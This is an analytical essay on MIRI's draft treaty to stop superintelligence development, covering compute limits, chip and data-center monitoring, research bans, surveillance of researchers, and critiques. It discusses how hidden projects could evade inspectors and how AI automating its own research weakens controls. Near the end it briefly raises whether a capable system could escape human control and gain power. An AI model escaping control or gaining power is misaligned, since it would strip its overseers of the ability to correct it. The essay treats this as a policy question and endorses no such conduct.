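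The rules on inference have quickly become outdated. Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that using the models of August 2025 could bring superintelligence much closer. Leicht reported in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) that by September 2026 researchers were increasingly finding that their models helped them build better ones faster. A site that trains nothing could therefore still serve a prohibited project. To rule this out, inspectors would need to know what people were asking the models to do, which is much more intrusive than measuring the traffic between chips.

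If a member suspected an undeclared site, it could request a challenge inspection. The host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But every inspection would need a consensus of the Executive Council, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The other side would still have its satellites, spies and defectors, and could treat a refusal as evidence of cheating.

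The Council could demand more monitoring of a violator, require it to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. The draft also lets a single member act on credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence. As a last resort, that member's armed forces could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment. The member would have to explain the action publicly and stop once the threat was gone, and the Council would review what it had done. Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear program as precedents. A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

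### What sixteen chips can do

An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that a developer gets 40 percent of the full speed out of 16 of them:

16 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second

10<sup>22</sup> ÷ (6.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 1.56 million seconds, or 18 days

A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP takes a hundred times as long, about five years. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days for the smaller run and two years for the larger one, because they assume the chip runs at 50 percent of full speed and uses less precise arithmetic, which it performs about twice as fast.

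The hardware limit therefore protects the upper threshold reasonably well but barely protects the lower one. Somebody with 16 legal, unmonitored chips could pass 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in under three weeks and reach about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> in a year. Training past the lower threshold without approval would be illegal, but no inspector would be monitoring the chips. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained at around 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP have so far seemed harmless.

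The limit on retraining older models could also be evaded. Sixteen chips reach 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in about six months, or in 73 days on MIRI's assumptions. Anyone can download the weights of many large models, so a developer could start with a model far more capable than any they could train from scratch on that hardware.

Lowering the hardware limit would not help much. Even a single H100 would pass 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in under ten months, so enforcing the lower threshold through hardware alone would require monitoring individual chips. The table shows the same calculation for clusters of other sizes, MIRI's schedule for registering them, and its view of how much satellites would help foreign inspectors find them.

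| H100-equivalents | Time to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Registered by | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Day 1 | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Day 1 | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Day 10 | Somewhat useful |
| 100 | 3 days | 9.5 months | Day 100 | No use |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Year 2 | No use |
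| 1 | 9.5 months | 79 years | Never | No use |

The schedule roughly matches how long a cluster of each size would take to complete a banned run under MIRI's faster assumptions. For example, a thousand chips would take 11.7 days, and the authorities should have found them by day 10. (The treaty text is stricter and gives countries 120 days to consolidate every group above the limit.) One of the largest sites, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, could finish a banned run before a challenge inspection began, so inspectors would have to be stationed there permanently.

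### Finding a data center

Very large sites are hard to hide. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published an estimate for Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. According to Cottier and Bye, the researchers counted the cooling units on satellite images and used their type and size to work out how much heat they could remove, and so how much computing equipment the buildings could power. One zone had nearly identical buildings but few cooling towers, so they concluded that it probably held no powerful AI chips. Water vapor above a tower and colored smears where fans had moved during the exposure suggested that buildings were running. The researchers used Huawei's estimated chip sales to work out which chips were inside.

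The result was 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The researchers also used the images to trace the site's construction. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page dates the clearing of the land to October 2023 and the start of operations in the first building to June 2025. Anyone monitoring the site with such images could therefore have seen work begin 20 months before the first building started operating.

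However, Horinger was not a secret. Work began with an official ceremony, and the researchers could check the images against Huawei's own documents. Their 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, a gap equal to more than 6,500 clusters of the largest size that MIRI would leave unmonitored. The images also don't show what the chips are computing. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore recommends such images as one method among several.

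Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect that detection may become quite difficult below 100. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly one fifteen-thousandth of the power at Horinger and too little for any satellite to detect. To find small sites, or computing spread across many of them, a government would depend on sales records, informers and ordinary police work. Those might be enough to find a company's project, but a state hiding its own project would control the police and many of the records.

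Arms control has faced this problem before. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but an inspector sent to check could also spy. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that each government chose its number by deciding how much uncertainty it would accept, not by technical calculation. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

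Daley argues that AI worsens the old trade-off between verification and secrecy. Better analysis of monitoring data would help inspectors detect cheating, but it would also let them infer more of the other side's secrets, and a government that feared this would want to give them less data. Shulman's forgetful AI inspectors were meant to solve the same problem. Daley adds that a country with a large lead would have little reason to accept monitoring if it expected the lead to last.

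Remote checks could reduce the need for foreign inspectors on site, but they are not ready. Scher and colleagues expect it would take another two to five years to develop chips that could reliably report their own use even if a capable state tried to cheat. Owners of existing chips could refuse a software update that reported the chips' location. Until the technology improves, inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to stay off.

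MIRI argues that a coalition does not need every state to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would catch up within a couple of years. They expect the two countries to get nearly all others to join by offering security and access to AI and, if necessary, imposing sanctions. This seems a good answer to the worry about a single holdout if that country has no chip industry. It is less convincing if the country has nuclear weapons, because an air strike on its data centers could start a nuclear war. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear program despite sanctions.

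These measures would intrude on most people much less than a camera worn around the neck. They would mainly burden companies and laboratories, though inspectors could also see personal information, including medical records, in the training data for monitored runs. Inspectors would have to examine this data under supervision and could not take it away. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could misuse powers to centralize computing and monitor its use, but they argue that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That is a serious argument for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it does not make a bad government any less likely to misuse the new powers.

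### What companies and governments had agreed by late 2026

Support for building such tools grew quickly in 2026. On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to help create ways to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), published the next day. They did not ask for an immediate halt.

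A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested starting inside the United States. Under one option, companies would have to devote perhaps 70 percent of their compute to serving outside customers and 25 percent to safety work whose code and results they published. Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check these shares. The government could begin almost at once because it already knows where the leading companies are, but auditors checking only known companies would not discover a hidden project.

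On September 12, the heads of the four biggest laboratories went further and endorsed slower development, all within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, with access to their models and internal records. But Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed competition, profit and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer thought China's position might change if its own companies saw similar dangers in their models. They also called the science of verification "nascent".

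At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which includes independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would continue to let the companies regulate themselves.

Diplomacy between the United States and China moved more slowly. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in May to open an official dialogue on AI, two years after the previous one, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that disputes over access and verification could disrupt the talks. After a summit in September, the US government announced the dialogue and a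 channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

None of these commitments gives one country the right to inspect a data center in another. The audits in the White House commitment are voluntary and domestic, and an incident channel carries only what each government chooses to report. On November 24, the research paper *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) described three approaches to checking promises about AI, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. According to the paper, the methods vary in maturity, and practical arrangements will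 need further research and testing. In MIRI's imagined path to its treaty, the United States and China open secure channels and begin to disclose their most important systems before they test inspection methods together. Of these steps, the two countries had announced only a channel by late 2026.

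## Monitoring researchers and restricting AI research, 2025 to 2026

Sixteen H100s, the most hardware that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored, need about five years for a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That figure holds only without algorithmic progress, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After three years, a model that once took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take one twenty-seventh as much:

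10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 3<sup>3</sup> ≈ 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP

(3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup>) ÷ (6.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 5.8 million seconds, or 67 days

Under MIRI's faster assumptions about the chips, the run would take only 27 days. A single H100, which would now need 79 years, could finish it in about four months after five years of such progress. To keep the same control over capabilities, inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third as large each year, eventually including home computers. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict the research as well as the chips.

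### How fast the requirement falls

Newer estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress differ widely. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold a year from the length of the tasks that models can complete, though one step of the calculation relies on only two families of models. A December 2025 analysis by the MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests that the rate might be 60-fold for "catch-up" progress, which means matching a capability that someone else has already reached. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts the measurable gains from one group of improvements at about 30 percent a year and argues that engineering optimizations eventually reach a limit.

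The table applies each rate for three years to a run that originally took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

| Yearly reduction | Compute needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 2.3 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 67 days |
| 3.5-fold | 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 42 days |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP | 12 minutes |

The steep trend in the last row is unlikely to last three years, but even one year at that rate would shorten the run to a month.

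It is also unclear what these estimates measure. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. The article also says that much of the apparent progress in algorithms may come from better training data. If so, someone who cleans up a dataset could weaken the chip limits as much as someone who invents an algorithm.

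The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) are somewhat encouraging for MIRI. They suggest that many measured algorithmic gains come from a few innovations that help more as training runs get larger. If so, a hidden project with 16 chips would get much less than the full 27-fold benefit, and a cap on compute would itself slow algorithmic progress.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Many people read the data as a sign of much faster progress. In an analysis for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, Cotra and Denain (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*) found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about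 0.156 a year since February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

This does not mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a company uses more compute or better data. A forum user, gw (2026), argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research to larger runs all at once. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that a change in how the models divide up text may have distorted the comparison. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), who published his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointed out that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. The data therefore show that one company's models began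 improving quickly, but they don't provide a new figure for the table.

### What the treaty would ban

Article VIII of MIRI's draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the treaty harder to verify. It names four kinds of work:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its capabilities or cut the compute it needs
- ways to spread training across many small sites, or to get around the compute thresholds
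- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, would remain legal. A Research Controls division within the treaty's technical body would sort restricted work into two classes. Scientists could continue "controlled" research if they let the division review it. "Banned" research would have to stop, and member countries could not fund, host, publish or teach it. For training runs large enough to need approval, developers could use only techniques on an official whitelist.

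The division could reinterpret or extend the categories, and the head of the technical body could change them immediately in an emergency. An emergency change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and the United States and China could each veto it. Scher and colleagues want this flexibility because a ban on today's machine learning might push researchers toward approaches that need fewer chips. They mention brain-inspired AI and the mapping of neural connections as fields the ban might eventually cover.

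Under Article IX, each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighboring fields, punish violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics, and the person's own government could observe. Officials could also track where these people worked and place auditors inside high-risk organizations, such as former AI laboratories. The draft leaves the penalties to each country. It cites the fines and prison terms of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and a footnote suggests countries might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

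The commentary also recommends incentives. One model is the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would have less reason to sell their skills. AI researchers who lost their jobs because of a treaty could present a similar problem, though most could presumably find other work in software.

Article X would protect informants, including researchers, suppliers and public officials. It would void any confidentiality agreement that prevented someone from reporting a violation, forbid retaliation against the person or their family, and require member countries to offer asylum and safe travel documents. The asylum provision has precedents, including a 1992 American law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. Scher and colleagues also considered paying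 informants but noted that governments might see this as bribing their citizens to defect.

### How many people to watch

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They started from the 2,708 names in the credits of six major models and adjusted upward for companies that publish no such lists. Far fewer people, probably hundreds, are critical to frontier development. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, around a million work for the main hardware companies, and several million to tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

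The table illustrates what it would take to interview everyone in each group once a year. It assumes that an interviewer can see 200 people a year and suspects one in every 1,000 innocent people. Both numbers are invented, and the last row assumes a group of 10 million people.

| Group | People | Interviewers | Innocent people suspected each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical to frontier development | Hundreds | 5 or fewer | 1 or fewer |
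| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | 25 | 5 |
| Attendees of leading conferences | 70,000 | 350 | 70 |
| Employees of hardware companies | 1 million | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| People with basic AI skills | 10 million | 50,000 | 10,000 |

For the first two groups, the scheme resembles the vetting that governments already do for people with access to nuclear secrets. It would burden people in these groups heavily, but nearly everyone else could ignore it. For the last group, it would be close to mass surveillance. Annual interviews would probably miss most violations in that group, so the authorities would want to read its members' messages and inspect their computers.

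How many people the authorities need to watch depends largely on how many chips a dangerous system requires. As long as it takes thousands of chips and a team that knows how to use them, watching a few thousand people is enough. If 16 chips or a home computer would do, almost anyone with basic skills could be a suspect. The research ban is meant to keep the compute requirement high, so if it failed, the chip limits would be less effective and the authorities would have more people to watch.

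### Small groups

Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret project. They concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware, working on an alternative to current methods, might escape notice.

A small group of researchers can greatly advance AI. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut compute needs about 7.2-fold according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. In 2017, its eight inventors trained their largest version in three and a half days on a single machine that would not have been monitored under MIRI's rules. The machine's eight chips together had less computing power than one H100.

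However, the inventors worked openly at Google, and other researchers spent years and used a great deal of compute finding out how much their design could do. A secret group could not easily do the same, so it might have an important idea without recognizing its importance. This difficulty gives some protection against secret projects, but the protection weakens as the group becomes able to do more with the same hardware.

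### When AI does the research

MIRI's plan to watch researchers and its rules on inference both assumed that AI systems could not yet do much of the research themselves. MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) had warned that AI might automate this kind of work relatively early, and that inspectors would then have to monitor more hardware.

By late 2026 the assumption was out of date. In July, AI company employees signed the open letter, reprinted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, which said that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research." Between August and October, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks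 at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist proposed another explanation: OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's may have done the same a year later. That could explain much of the acceleration, but it would not show that AI contributes little to research now. METR's *Review of the "Risks from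 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by July 2026, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

A treaty would hold compute roughly fixed, and nobody has observed AI research under those conditions. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says the key question is whether AI systems that improve AI can keep speeding up progress without more compute. METR's findings made him moderately more confident that they can. If he is right, a treaty that stopped large training runs but let existing models keep working might not stay effective for long. Scher and colleagues accept that once AI can substantially automate AI development, governments must control the use of models as well as their training.

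Most of Article IX would also work less well. Officials can interview scientists or notice when they change jobs, but they can't track copies of an AI model this way. Secret projects would also be less likely to be reported by someone involved. Suppose that everyone who knows about a project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 people in the project, the chance of at least one report that year is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87 percent. If AI does most of the work and only ten people know, the chance is about 10 percent.

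Automated research would be easier to monitor than human research in one respect, because AI systems at a declared site can leave complete records of their work, which human researchers do not. Inspectors could search those records, perhaps with help from other AI systems. But they would not see a model that someone had downloaded and was running on 16 unmonitored chips. The technical body would also have trouble judging which models were capable enough to worry about. METR's evaluators found that abilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

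### Secret science

A ban on publishing research is a prior restraint, meaning the government prevents speech instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts are usually very reluctant to allow this. MIRI's main precedent is the "born secret" rule in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out alone.

The rule nearly faced a decisive court test in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The article's author had pieced it together largely from public sources. A federal judge temporarily blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. As Scher and colleagues acknowledge, the Supreme Court therefore never decided whether the rule violates the right to free speech.

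The episode is also an imperfect precedent for AI. No catastrophe followed when the secret came out, in part because readers of the article still had no plutonium. Someone who read about a much more efficient way to train AI might already own everything needed to use it, so secrecy is more important for AI than it was for the bomb, and a leak is harder to contain.

Until 1996, the United States treated much encryption technology as a munition and restricted its export. Scher and colleagues cite these controls as a model for restricting AI research, but encryption now protects ordinary banking and shopping, and a stricter ban might have delayed those uses. A ban on AI research could also delay useful applications, and the loss would be hard to measure because nobody would know what the researchers might have found.

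Vague categories make the problem worse. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad. Nobody has found a clear line between narrow AI and AGI, so a chemist who improves a model for drug discovery could not rule out that the improvement would also help a general-purpose system. She could ask the Research Controls division for a ruling, but if she were cautious, she might choose another topic instead. Officials would have a reason to rule against her in doubtful cases, since they would take the blame for a disaster but not for a missed discovery.

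The draft would also give governments a list of experts to watch and the legal power to silence them, and a later government could use both against its critics. This is a smaller version of Bostrom's turnkey totalitarianism. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, and that narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries would reduce the risk of abuse. They also argue that if research continues, governments may eventually have to choose between monitoring home computers and giving up control. They doubt that such monitoring is possible and consider it "certainly not morally desirable".

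This is a good argument for acting early, and people who care about privacy should take it seriously, but it works only if the ban holds. If research continued in secret, or in countries outside the treaty, governments would still face the choice about home computers, and by then they would have agencies with experience in policing research.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, rejected global control of AI in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023). He argued that many countries would never give up AI development while their rivals continued, and that a worldwide regulator would be unwise and unlikely to work. He preferred ongoing communication among governments, developers and professional bodies, with international agreements on particular malicious uses. That approach would preserve much more freedom than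 global control, but it offers little protection against a developer who ignores everyone else.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more detailed case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They contrasted nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands, with resilience, which prepares society to withstand its misuse. They argued that nonproliferation is hard to enforce because the necessary knowledge has already spread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also argued that it leaves the world dependent on a few developers, so that one failure could do great damage. They favored defenses such as better cybersecurity, which help even if restrictions on AI fail.

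Scher and colleagues favor such defenses too, but like Bostrom, they doubt that defense can always keep up with attack. They add that even where it eventually does, attackers may get the new tools first. The two sides also disagree about the threat. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, because organizations are slow to adopt new technology, and they doubt that a single system could suddenly escape human control. If they are right, policing research would greatly restrict freedom while adding little safety. METR's findings make rapid progress inside a laboratory more plausible, but they do not show how quickly a more capable system could gain power outside it.
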